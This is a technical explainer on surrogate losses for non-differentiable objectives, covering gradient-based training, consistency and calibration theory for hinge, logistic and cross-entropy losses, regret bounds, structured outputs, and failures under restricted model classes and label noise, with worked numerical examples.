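# Surrogate losses for non-differentiable objectives and what is lost in the relaxation

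## Why training replaces the score that matters

A surrogate loss is a function that a machine-learning system minimises during training in place of the score people will later judge it by. This practice is nearly universal. For example, engineers judge an image classifier by how often it names the right object, but train it on a different quantity because the standard training method cannot work with a count of right answers.

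A *model* is a formula that turns an input into an output, and machine learning fits it by adjusting numbers in the formula called *parameters*. A simple spam filter may have a handful of parameters, while a large language model has billions. A *loss* is a number that measures the error on one example. The *risk* is the average loss over all the examples the model could be given, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, so training uses the average loss over a finite collection of examples.

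Training usually proceeds by *gradient descent*. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter goes up slightly and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again and repeats. Patel, Hodan and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, write the step as

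θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∂l(z, y)/∂θₜ

where θ stands for the parameters, z for the model's output, y for the correct answer, l for the loss and η for a step size, the learning rate. Methods that need no gradient do exist, such as evolutionary search, which tries out changes and keeps the good ones, but according to *Learning Surrogate Losses* (2019) they take too long to run. So training depends on slopes, and where the loss is flat the parameters stay where they are.

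### A score with no slope

Suppose a spam filter has one parameter, b, and learns from four emails. Two ordinary emails contain 1 and 2 suspicious words, and two spam emails contain 4 and 5. The filter gives an email with x suspicious words the score f = x − b and labels it as spam when the score is zero or more. Its accuracy on these emails depends on b.

| Threshold b | Correct labels | Accuracy |
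|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| above 1, up to 2 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| above 2, up to 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| above 4, up to 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| above 5 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Suppose training starts with the threshold b at 1.5. Moving b to 1.4 or 1.6 leaves accuracy at 75%, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes b, even though a perfect threshold is nearby. Accuracy jumps at b = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the gradient is undefined at those values.

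Training can use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), in place of accuracy, where y is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail. Its slope is never zero. With a learning rate of 1, three gradient steps on the average loss move b from 1.5 to 1.72, then 1.92, then 2.08. Accuracy stays at 75% for the first two steps and reaches 100% on the third.

Adding parameters does not remove the flatness, because the flatness arises at the end of the computation, where scores become decisions. *A Unified Framework of Surrogate Loss by Refactoring and Interpolation* (2020) separates a decoder, which might pick the class with the highest score, from an evaluator, which compares that choice with the correct answer. Neither usually has a useful derivative. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, list many more operations with the same problem, including rounding, sorting, ranking and looking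 up an item by its index. Apart from the lack of useful gradients, minimising a discrete loss directly is typically NP-hard, as *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) points out, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Scores for richer outputs have the same problem. In image segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tumour. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels shared by the marked region A and the true region B, divided by the number in either region, or |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two region sizes, or 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). If the true region has 4 pixels, the model marks 6, and 3 coincide, then IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43, and Dice is 6/10. For a single pair of regions, each score can be calculated from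 the other, and *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the conversion IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

A segmentation model typically produces a probability for each pixel and marks those above one half. Suppose the one missed tumour pixel has probability 0.30. Raising it to 0.49 improves the prediction but leaves IoU at 3/7, while raising it to 0.51 marks the pixel and IoU jumps to 4/7.

A common score for machine translation is BLEU. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) defines it using the share of a translation's phrases that also occur in human reference translations, with a cap on credit for repeats. This share is calculated separately for phrases of one, two, three and four words, and BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible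 next word and, in the simplest arrangement, outputs the likeliest. If the probability of "house" falls from 0.61 to 0.58 and that of "home" rises by the same amount, "house" is still the likeliest word, so the sentence and its BLEU score stay the same.

### Five ways to build a substitute

Designers have found several ways to put a slope back.

- They can replace the error count with a convex function that lies on or above it, such as the hinge loss or a suitably scaled logistic loss. Convexity means that any local minimum is also the global one, which, as Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, explain, makes such losses easy to optimise.
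- They can extend a set function continuously. IoU assigns a number to each possible set of wrongly marked pixels, and the Lovász extension fills in values between those sets.
- They can put probabilities into the metric's own formula. Soft Dice, for example, is 2Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability for pixel i and yᵢ is 1 inside the true region and 0 outside.
- They can let the model choose its output at random and maximise the expected score. A small change in the parameters then changes the odds of each output, and the average score moves smoothly even though the score of any one output does not.
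- They can train a second network to imitate the metric and use its output as the loss, since a neural network has gradients by construction.

Many of these constructions have a parameter that controls how closely they approximate the original function. Paulus and colleagues, for example, soften a step function to 1 / (1 + e^(−x/τ)). A small τ keeps the function close to the step, but its gradients vanish almost everywhere. A large τ gives useful gradients, but of a function that resembles the step less.

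### When a substitute is a good one

The *target loss* is the score that people care about, written so that lower is better. For accuracy, it is the error rate. The *surrogate loss* is the function that training minimises instead. A *link function* turns the model's real-valued output into a discrete prediction; in the spam filter, it takes the sign of f. *Excess risk* is a model's risk minus the lowest achievable risk, and it is defined for both the target and the surrogate loss.

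A surrogate together with its link is *consistent* if driving the excess surrogate risk to zero always drives the excess target risk to zero. With S for the surrogate, T for the target, ψ for the link and a star for the lowest achievable risk, every sequence of models f₁, f₂, … must satisfy

R_S(fₖ) → R_S* implies R_T(ψ ∘ fₖ) → R_T*

for every distribution of the data. Many papers use the word "calibrated" for this property or a near equivalent. It has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities, which are predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies.

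Whether a surrogate is consistent depends partly on the link, which turns scores into predictions. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) illustrates this with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which is consistent for the error rate when the link is the sign of the score. Consistency fails if the link instead predicts the positive class only for scores of 1 or more. Suppose that 70% of a group of identical-looking cases are positive. A score of 1 minimizes their hinge risk, at 0.6. A score of 0.999 has a risk of 0.6004, which is almost as low, but the altered link turns it into a negative prediction and gets 70% of the cases wrong.

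### Three gaps

Suppose a commuter has thirty minutes to reach the station and wants to miss as few trains as possible, but chooses the route with the lowest average lateness. Route A takes 31 minutes every day. Route B takes 25 minutes on nine days in ten and two hours on the tenth. Average lateness is one minute on A and nine on B, so the commuter takes A and misses every train, when taking B would have meant missing only one in ten. This is a *relaxation gap*, a loss in target score that arises because the choice that minimises the surrogate (average lateness) does not minimise the target (missed trains).

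If there were also a cycle path that always took 20 minutes, it would have the lowest average lateness and miss no trains. The surrogate would point to the right choice, but the commuter wouldn't make it because they have never heard of the path. This is a *fitting gap*, which *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) attributes in machine learning to finite data, limited model capacity and the difficulty of optimisation.

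The *specification gap* is the difference between scoring well on the target metric and doing what its designers wanted. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts medical imaging with a running race, where the measured time is exactly what everybody cares about. In one of its examples, an image contains three structures, and a prediction that finds only one of them gets a higher Dice score than a prediction that finds all three. A doctor counting tumours would prefer the second prediction, and no improvement in the training loss would change which one scores higher.

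The three gaps interact too much to be measured separately and added up. *EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives a small example with training points at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, of which only the last is positive, and the same model as the spam filter, f = x − b. Any b between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three correctly. The logistic loss (which the paper calls cross-entropy) has its minimum at b = 0.7 and the hinge loss anywhere from 0.75 to 1, so both get the positive point wrong. The paper's own method, which maximises the expected accuracy of a randomised classifier, reaches b = 0.125 and classifies all three points correctly.

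The error here depends on the model's fixed slope of 1 as well as on the relaxation. With a slope of 8, f = 8x − 1 gives scores of −3, −1 and 1, the hinge loss falls to zero, and every point is classified correctly. Either a better loss or a more flexible model removes the error, so there is no fact about how much of it is due to each.

Narrowing one gap can also fail to improve the final score. On ten tabular datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues' method had the best or equal-best accuracy on nine in training but only six in testing, while an off-the-shelf logistic regression rose from four to seven. Sometimes narrowing one gap widens another. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) describes an inconsistent surrogate that can never guarantee removing the last bit of target error but needs far less accurate optimisation to remove the rest. It could therefore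 be the better choice when that last bit is small.

A surrogate that matches the metric more closely does not always train a better model. In *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning*, Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler (2026) wanted a model that sharpens coarse rainfall maps to reproduce the area, perimeter and number of separate rain patches. They tried a softened formula for these quantities and a network trained to imitate them. The network explained 99% of the variance in the true values and the formula 67%. But adding the network as an extra training loss left the error on the target score at 3.25, against 3.21 without it, while adding the formula cut the error to 2.74. Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler attribute this to the constraint that keeps the network's gradients stable, which also blurs them. The formula may also have done better because it was much closer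 to the true values on the log-scaled distance used as the target score (1.03 against 5.73).

### What proofs, experiments and human judges can establish

A consistency proof applies to an idealised minimiser. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) calls consistency "only a property at the optimum", and real training stops short of the optimum. The classical theory also allows the model to be any function. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which deals with training language models on people's preferences, stresses that the classical guarantee no longer applies once the model comes from a restricted class, such as neural networks of a given design. The three-point example above shows how bad the result can be.

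A trained model reflects its architecture, data, tuning and random seed as well as its loss, so an experiment can show the effect of the loss only if the rest stays fixed. In *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) changed only the loss in models that rank patients by risk, across eighteen datasets. The target was the share of patient pairs in the right order. A loss shaped like this target did about as well on it as the standard losses, but no better. However, its value tracked the target more closely during training, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 to 0.99, compared with slightly below zero to about 0.53 for the standard losses. The standard losses can keep falling while the scores spread out and the order of the patients stays the same, so a falling training curve is weak evidence that the target is improving. Reinke and colleagues also warn that neural networks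 give varying results even with fixed seeds, and that some researchers report only their best run.

Neither kind of evidence addresses the specification gap, because both take the target score as given. Human evaluation tests the score itself. Papineni and colleagues had twenty people rate translations of fifty Chinese sentences, produced by three systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for those who also spoke Chinese. These correlations are high, but they rest on five translators. They also apply to translations that already existed, and a system trained to raise BLEU may do so in ways that none of the five used.

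## Proofs that a convex surrogate can recover the best classifier

The theory is most complete for problems with two labels, +1 and −1, where the model gives each input a score f and the link takes its sign. Researchers call the product m = yf the *margin*. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. A *margin loss* is a surrogate φ(m) that depends only on this product. Four are common:

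| Loss | φ(m) | Slope at m = 0 | Best score if 70% of labels are +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | −1/2 | 0.85 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | −1 | 0.42 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | −2 | 0.40 |

Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, and logistic regression minimises the logistic loss. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one, minimises the exponential loss. The four best scores in the last column differ in size, but all are positive, so each loss leads to the right prediction for these inputs. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows which losses lead to the right prediction for every label probability, and how much accuracy a model can lose if it only comes close to the minimum.

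### One input at a time

Their argument starts with a single input. Let η be the probability that its label is +1. (The literature reuses two letters from the previous section: η is no longer a learning rate, and ψ below is a bound rather than a link.) A model that gives this input the score s has an expected surrogate loss of

C(s) = ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s)

If the model class is unrestricted, so that every input can have its own score, minimising the surrogate risk means minimising C separately at each input. The surrogate has the right minimiser if the best s is positive whenever η is above one half and negative whenever η is below one half.

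Let H(η) be the lowest value of C over all scores, and H⁻(η) the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. The surrogate is consistent exactly when H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than one half, which means that a wrong prediction must always raise the surrogate loss above its minimum.

With the logistic loss and η = 0.7, C has its minimum of 0.611 at a score of 0.85. Among scores that are not positive, zero gives the lowest C, which is ln 2, or 0.693. A wrong prediction therefore raises the surrogate loss at least 0.082 above its minimum. It also raises the error rate on this input from 30% to 70%, an increase of 0.4 in target loss.

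The same comparison works for any η. Write θ for |2η − 1|, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain label. A wrong prediction costs exactly θ in target loss and at least

H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2)

in surrogate loss. The *ψ-transform*, ψ(θ), is this difference if it is a convex function of θ, and otherwise the largest convex function that lies below it.

Convexity matters when the argument moves from one input to the whole distribution. The excess error is the average of θ over all inputs, counting zero wherever the prediction is right. The excess surrogate risk is at least the average of ψ(θ), counted in the same way. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average, so

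ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

This bound holds for every model and every data distribution. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no better bound of this form exists. For any θ, there is a distribution with only two inputs, and a model whose excess error on it is θ and whose excess surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to ψ(θ).

### The slope at zero

A convex margin loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative, which makes consistency much quicker to check.

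To see why this is enough, note that the slope of C at a score of zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so raising the score from zero lowers the expected loss. Since C is convex, its lowest values must lie on the positive side, and no score of zero or less can do better than C(0) = φ(0). That gives H⁻(η) = φ(0), and the transform simplifies to

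ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

The hinge loss passes the test because its kink is at a margin of 1. Moving the kink to zero, which gives max(0, −m), makes it fail. A score of zero then has zero loss whatever the label, so a model can reach the minimum without learning anything.

Bartlett and colleagues give a less obvious example of failure, a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above. It is strictly convex, always decreasing, and never below the error count, so it satisfies the usual recipe for a convex surrogate. But its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero, so the best score is exactly zero for any η between one third and two thirds. An input with a 40% chance of being positive and one with a 60% chance then get the same score and the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

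A nonconvex surrogate can also be consistent. The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(m), is one example, and it has the same transform as the hinge loss.

### What a small excess risk guarantees

The simplified formula gives the transforms of the four losses. For the hinge loss, φ(0) = 1 and H(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, which equals 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. For the logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2 and H(η) is the entropy of the label, −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). The last two columns of the table below show the largest possible excess error at two levels of excess surrogate risk.

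| Loss | ψ(θ) | Surrogate excess 0.01 | Surrogate excess 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | \|θ\| | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Logistic | ((1 + θ)/2) ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) ln(1 − θ) | 0.14 | 0.014 |

If a model's hinge risk is within 0.01 of the minimum, its error rate is at most one percentage point above that of the best possible classifier. The same gap in logistic risk guarantees only that the error rate is within 14 points of the best. Shrinking that 14-point bound tenfold requires a logistic risk about a hundred times closer to the minimum.

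Some of the difference between the losses comes from their scale. Multiplying a loss by a constant changes the numbers in the table but not the best model. For instance, using base-2 logarithms changes the logistic entry from 0.14 to 0.12. Rescaling does not affect the contrast between a straight line and a square root, which matters more as the excess risk shrinks.

The 14-point loss can happen, but only with very noisy labels. If every input has a 57% chance of being positive and the model gives them all a score just below zero, its error rate is 57%, when the lowest possible is 43%. Its logistic risk is about 0.693, and the minimum is 0.683.

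Cleaner labels give a much better guarantee. If one of the two labels has probability at least 0.9 at every input, θ is never below 0.8. At θ = 0.8 the logistic transform is 0.368, or 0.46 per unit of excess error, and this ratio increases with θ. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 then allows at most 0.022 of excess error. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version for data in which few inputs have two nearly equally likely labels. The improvement does not require knowing how noisy the labels are.

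### Piecewise-linear and smooth losses

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) shows that the linear bound for the hinge loss and the square-root bounds for the others fit a general pattern, which holds for any target with finitely many possible predictions. If a consistent surrogate is convex and piecewise linear, the excess target risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. If the surrogate is smooth and curves upwards around a point where the best prediction changes, the bound can be no better than proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate risk.

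The difference comes from inputs that are close to a tie. As η approaches one half, the best logistic score approaches zero. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so moving a small distance from it raises the loss by roughly the square of that distance. A score of zero therefore adds only about θ²/2 to the surrogate loss, while the extra error is θ. For the hinge loss, the best score stays at 1 or −1 however close the tie is. The expected loss changes linearly, with slope θ, over the one unit between that score and zero, so a score of zero adds θ to the surrogate loss.

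Frongillo and Waggoner's proof generalises this picture. For any fixed distribution of labels, every consistent surrogate has a finite exchange rate between target and surrogate loss. But with the logistic loss, the rate is about 20 at θ = 0.1 and 200 at θ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 0. A piecewise-linear surrogate divides the possible label distributions into finitely many regions with flat sides, and a single score is optimal throughout each region. Both kinds of excess risk are linear inside a region, so it is enough to check the exchange rate at the corners. There are finitely many corners, so the largest rate is finite.

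Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, proved that the best bound on excess classification error grows at exactly a square-root rate in the excess surrogate loss, when that excess is small. The result holds for convex margin losses that are twice continuously differentiable, with a slope of the right sign and positive curvature at zero. They also extended it to the common smooth losses for multiclass classification.

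This doesn't make the hinge loss better overall, because smooth losses can be easier to learn. With n training examples, Frongillo and Waggoner expect the excess surrogate risk to shrink roughly like 1/√n for a piecewise-linear loss, while 1/n is typical for a smooth one. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples would bring the hinge risk within 0.01 of its minimum and the logistic risk within 0.0001. But the logistic loss's guarantee for classification depends on the square root of its excess risk, which is also 0.01, so the two guarantees are equal. They point out that an earlier argument that the hinge loss is superior assumed every surrogate could be learned equally fast.

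Many researchers took this for an unavoidable trade-off, but it is not. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, constructed a convex, smooth surrogate with a linear bound for every target with finitely many predictions. In April 2026 Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, gave a simpler recipe, which for two labels includes Cao and colleagues' loss as a special case. They keep the loss straight around zero and bend it only further out. Their logistic version is

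- 1 + 2 ln 2 − m for margins between −1 and 1,
- 2 ln(1 + e^(1−m)) for margins above 1,
- 2 + 2 ln(1 + e^(−1−m)) for margins below −1.

The slope is −1 on both sides of each join, so the gradient never jumps. The expected loss is θ lower at a score of 1 than at zero, so ψ(θ) is at least θ. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.01, as with the hinge loss. This does not contradict the square-root theorem, because that theorem requires positive curvature at zero and the new loss has none there.

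If the straight part of the loss runs from −τ to τ, the guarantee is the excess surrogate risk divided by τ, so a very narrow straight part gives a weak guarantee. The construction clearly improves optimisation, because gradient descent on smooth convex functions has a guaranteed error that shrinks like 1/T after T steps, compared with 1/√T for functions with kinks. It is less clear whether it also reduces the number of examples needed, because Bartlett and colleagues derive their faster learning rates from strict convexity, and a loss with a straight segment is not strictly convex.

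### More than two classes

With many classes, the model gives each class c a score f_c and predicts the class with the highest. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss:

−f_y + ln Σ e^(f_c)

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over all classes. Dividing each e^(f_c) by their sum turns the scores into predicted probabilities q. If the true class probabilities are p, the excess surrogate risk at an input is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p_c ln(p_c/q_c), which is zero only when q equals p. At the minimum, the highest score therefore belongs to the likeliest class, and cross-entropy is consistent.

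By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between p and q sum to at most the square root of twice the divergence. The excess error is at most that sum, so an excess cross-entropy of 0.01 means an excess error of at most 0.14 for any number of classes, the same bound as in the two-class case.

The hinge loss does not extend so well. The best-known multiclass version, due to Crammer and Singer, is

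max(0, 1 + max f_c − f_y)

where the inner maximum is over the wrong classes. It is zero when the correct class leads all the others by at least 1. As *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* notes, this loss is inconsistent for the error rate unless some class has a probability of at least one half.

Suppose an input's three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the label. Raising the first score by t, where t is at most 1, lowers the loss to 1 − t in 40% of cases and raises it to 1 + t in the other 60%, so the expected loss rises to 1 + 0.2t. The expected loss is lowest when all three scores are tied, and the same would be true if the second class were the likeliest. The best scores therefore don't indicate which class to choose, and no amount of data or model capacity helps, because the gap comes entirely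 from the relaxation.

If the first class had a probability of 0.6, the same calculation would give 1 − 0.2t, and the model would learn to score that class highest. The failure therefore cannot occur with two classes, because one always has at least half the probability. It may also do little harm when nearly every input has one obvious label. For three classes, the loss is consistent if the classifier is allowed to abstain, and in that problem the tie is the right answer.

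The newer smooth losses also run into trouble when there are more than two classes. Mohri and Zhong sum Linear-Core losses over pairs of classes and state the same linear bound for the sum. In the proof, they assume that one set of scores can give every pair its best margin at once, which is generally impossible. For example, with class probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, the best margins in the logistic version are 1.04 between the first and second classes, 2.48 between the second and third, and 2.53 between the first and third. For any one set of scores, the first two margins must add up to the third, but here they add up to 3.52.

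With three labels, the optimal scores are a compromise and the linear guarantee for this loss fails, although it holds for two. A model that gives the first two classes equal scores, has the best possible scores given that tie, and predicts the second class has an excess error of 0.02 but an excess surrogate risk of only about 0.0034. If the probabilities are 0.451, 0.449 and 0.10 instead, the excess error is ten times smaller and the excess surrogate risk about a hundred times smaller, so the excess error again scales as the square root of the excess surrogate risk.

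Cao and colleagues' construction works for many classes. Their surrogate assigns each possible prediction a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and its excess risk is at least the weighted average of the predictions' excess target risks. The link picks the prediction with the largest weight. With N possible predictions, that weight is at least 1/N, so the excess target risk is at most N times the excess surrogate risk. For ordinary classification, one version of the loss looks like cross-entropy with a bounded correction to the scores. Computing the correction takes little more than sorting the scores, and the link picks the class with the highest score.

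### Outputs with many parts

The factor N becomes a serious problem when a prediction has many parts. A sequence of 20 yes-or-no labels has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values, so a surrogate can be consistent for such a problem and still give no useful guarantee.

The *calibration function* gives, for each ε, the smallest excess surrogate risk that a model can have while its excess target risk is at least ε. For two labels and a convex margin loss, it is the ψ-transform. To guarantee an excess target risk below ε, training has to bring the excess surrogate risk below the function's value at ε. If that value is tiny, training must minimize the surrogate risk almost exactly.

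*On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* calculates the function for a quadratic surrogate that is consistent for any target loss L:

(1/2k) Σ (f_c + L(c, y))²

Here k is the number of possible outputs, and the sum runs over all of them. At the minimum, each output's score equals the negative of its expected target loss, so the output with the highest score is the best prediction.

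When the target is exact-match error, a sequence counts as wrong unless all 20 labels are right. The worst case is an input with only two plausible sequences, with probabilities (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2. Their ideal scores differ by ε, so moving each by ε/2 can create a tie, and the model may then choose the wrong one. This changes only two of the surrogate's k squared terms, by ε²/4 each, so the excess surrogate risk is ε²/(4k). For ε = 0.1 and 20 labels, that is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

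The guarantee is much stronger if the target is the Hamming loss, the share of the 20 labels that are wrong, and each sequence's score must be a sum of separate scores for its labels. The model then can't adjust two sequences in isolation, because changing one label's score affects half of all sequences. With T labels the calibration function is ε²/8T, which is about 0.00006 in the example and 26,000 times larger than before. Both changes are necessary. With the Hamming loss but unrestricted scores, the function is still at most ε²/2k.

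The paper also converts these values into training time. The number of stochastic gradient steps sufficient to guarantee the target accuracy grows with the inverse square of the calibration function. A factor of 26,000 therefore becomes nearly 700 million, before counting other constants that also favour the Hamming loss. Each step uses a fresh example, so the same factor applies to the amount of data. These are worst-case guarantees for one algorithm and do not prove that learning must be this slow, but they show that consistency alone does not guarantee success with any realistic amount of training.

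The calibration function also explains the advantage of the inconsistent surrogate mentioned in the previous section. Suppose the million sequences fall into ten equal groups, and the target loss is 1 for choosing the wrong group but only 0.1 for choosing the wrong sequence within the right group. If the model has to give all sequences in a group the same score, the calibration function is zero up to ε = 0.05, so there is no guarantee below that level. Above it, the function depends on the number of groups rather than the number of sequences. However, the model cannot tell the sequences in a group apart, which can raise the target loss by up to 0.1.

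The structure of the target loss also tightens Cao and colleagues' linear bound. With a suitable choice of weights, the factor N falls to at most one more than the number of dimensions needed to describe the target loss. For the Hamming loss on 20 labels, that reduces it from about a million to 21. However, computing each gradient requires finding the best weights over all possible outputs, and Mohri and Zhong object that the construction does not address how much computation this takes when there are exponentially many outputs.

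## Proofs of where the guarantee stops

The consistency theorems assume an unrestricted model class, and a very simple restricted class is enough to break their guarantee.

Suppose each input is a single number x, the model's score is wx, and training adjusts only w. Of the data, 80% lie at x = 1 and have the label plus, while 20% lie at x = 10 and have the label minus. Both inputs are positive, so wx has the same sign at both. Any positive w gets 20% of the data wrong, and any negative w gets 80% wrong. The hinge risk is

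0.8 max(0, 1 − w) + 0.2 max(0, 1 + 10w)

| w | Hinge risk | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.96 | 80% |
| −0.1 | 0.88 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.20 | 20% |

The hinge risk is lowest at w = −0.1, so minimising it produces the worse classifier. Changing w moves the score at x = 10 ten times as far as the score at x = 1, which outweighs the smaller number of examples at x = 10.

This does not contradict the consistency theorem, because an unrestricted function could score 1 at the first input and −1 at the second, with no hinge loss and no errors. As in the earlier example with three training points, either a more flexible model or a method that minimized the number of errors would avoid the mistake.

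Adding a constant to the score, so that it becomes wx + b, solves the problem for these data but not in general. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) describes a symmetric version of the example in which adding the constant does not help. For example, 40% of the data could be at 0.1 with the label plus, 40% at −0.1 with the label minus, 10% at −1 with the label plus, and 10% at 1 with the label minus. Predicting plus to the right of zero and minus to the left gets only the outer 20% wrong.

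By symmetry the best constant is zero, so 80% of the data have a margin of 0.1w and 20% have a margin of −w. For a margin loss φ, the slope of the risk at w = 0 is

φ′(0) × (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1) = −0.12 φ′(0)

Every consistent convex loss has a negative φ′(0), so this slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w, which misclassifies 80% of the data. If the inner points lie at ±0.01 instead, outer points making up 1% of the data are enough to make the minimizing w negative. Minimizing any such loss then gives a classifier with 99% error, even though another classifier in the class has 1% error.

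Ben-David and colleagues also give conditions that limit the error rate of the hinge-loss minimiser. Suppose some linear classifier keeps all its scores between −10 and 10 and gives 99% of the data a margin of at least 1. Each remaining example has a hinge loss of at most 11, so this classifier's hinge risk is at most 0.11. The minimiser's hinge risk is no higher, and hinge risk is never below the error rate, so the minimiser gets at most 11% wrong. No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two. The worst case for the logistic loss grows with the range of scores at a similar rate, but for the squared hinge loss it grows with the square of the range, and for the exponential loss it grows exponentially.

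### Label noise

In these examples, no classifier in the class is right everywhere. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) describes a failure that needs only random label errors. The data are four positive points with two features each: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. The sign of the first feature classifies all four correctly.

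If each label is flipped with probability 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the weights that minimise the logistic risk over scores of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are about w₁ = 2.45 and w₂ = 9.27.

| Example | Copies | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.45 | plus |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | −0.14 | minus |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.98 | plus |

The classifier now gets half the examples wrong. With 10% noise, the ideal logistic score for every example is ln 9, or about 2.2. Bringing the three small examples near that score with the first weight alone would require a w₁ of about 110. The example at (1, 0) would then score 110, and its occasional flipped copies would each incur an extremely large loss. Training therefore keeps w₁ small and relies on w₂. The example at (0.02, 0.10) has the largest second feature, and it pulls w₂ up far enough to push the scores of the other two small examples below zero.

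Long and Servedio prove that such a dataset exists for every noise rate below one half and every loss in a broad family. The family contains convex, smooth losses that never increase, slope downwards at a margin of zero and approach zero as the margin grows, including the logistic loss and AdaBoost's exponential loss. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

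The model class here contains a classifier that is right everywhere but not the ideal scores, and the surrogate's guarantee depends on the scores. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, therefore blame the linear model rather than convexity. They prove that a boosting algorithm that minimises the same convex losses learns the best classifier on these data at any noise level, provided it builds decision trees, which can give each of the three distinct points its own score.

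A loss can be immune to label noise and still not produce an accurate classifier. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m for margin m, keeps the same minimiser when labels are flipped at random, as long as the norm of the weights is bounded. However, *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives separable data on which this minimiser misclassifies half the examples even without noise. The minimiser points in the direction of the average example, with negative examples reversed, and a few examples with large norm can dominate that average.

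### Bounds for a particular class of models

The classical bounds compare a model with the best function of any kind. *H-consistency bounds*, which Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced in 2022, compare it with the best model in the class H that training actually searches. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives a general treatment, in which the bounds take the form

R_T(h) − R_T*(H) + M_T(H) ≤ Γ(R_S(h) − R_S*(H) + M_S(H))

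for every model h in H. Here R*(H) is the lowest risk in the class, and Γ is an increasing function that depends on the losses and the class. M(H) is the *minimizability gap*, which is R*(H) minus the average, over inputs, of the lowest expected loss that any model in H achieves at that input. That average allows a different model for each input, so the gap measures what the class loses by having to use one model for all of them.

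In the wx example, w = 1 has no hinge loss at x = 1 and w = −0.1 has none at x = 10. The average is therefore zero, and the surrogate's gap is 0.88. The target's gap is 0.2 by the same reasoning. Γ leaves its argument unchanged in this case, so at w = −0.1 the bound becomes

excess error + 0.2 ≤ 0 + 0.88

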